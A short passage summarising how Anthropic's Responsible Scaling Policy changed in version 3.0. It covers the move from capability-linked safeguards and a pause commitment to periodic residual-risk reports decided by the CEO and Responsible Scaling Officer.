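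Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing. Under the current policy, every three to six months Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and they don't have to state in advance what probability of catastrophe would be too high.
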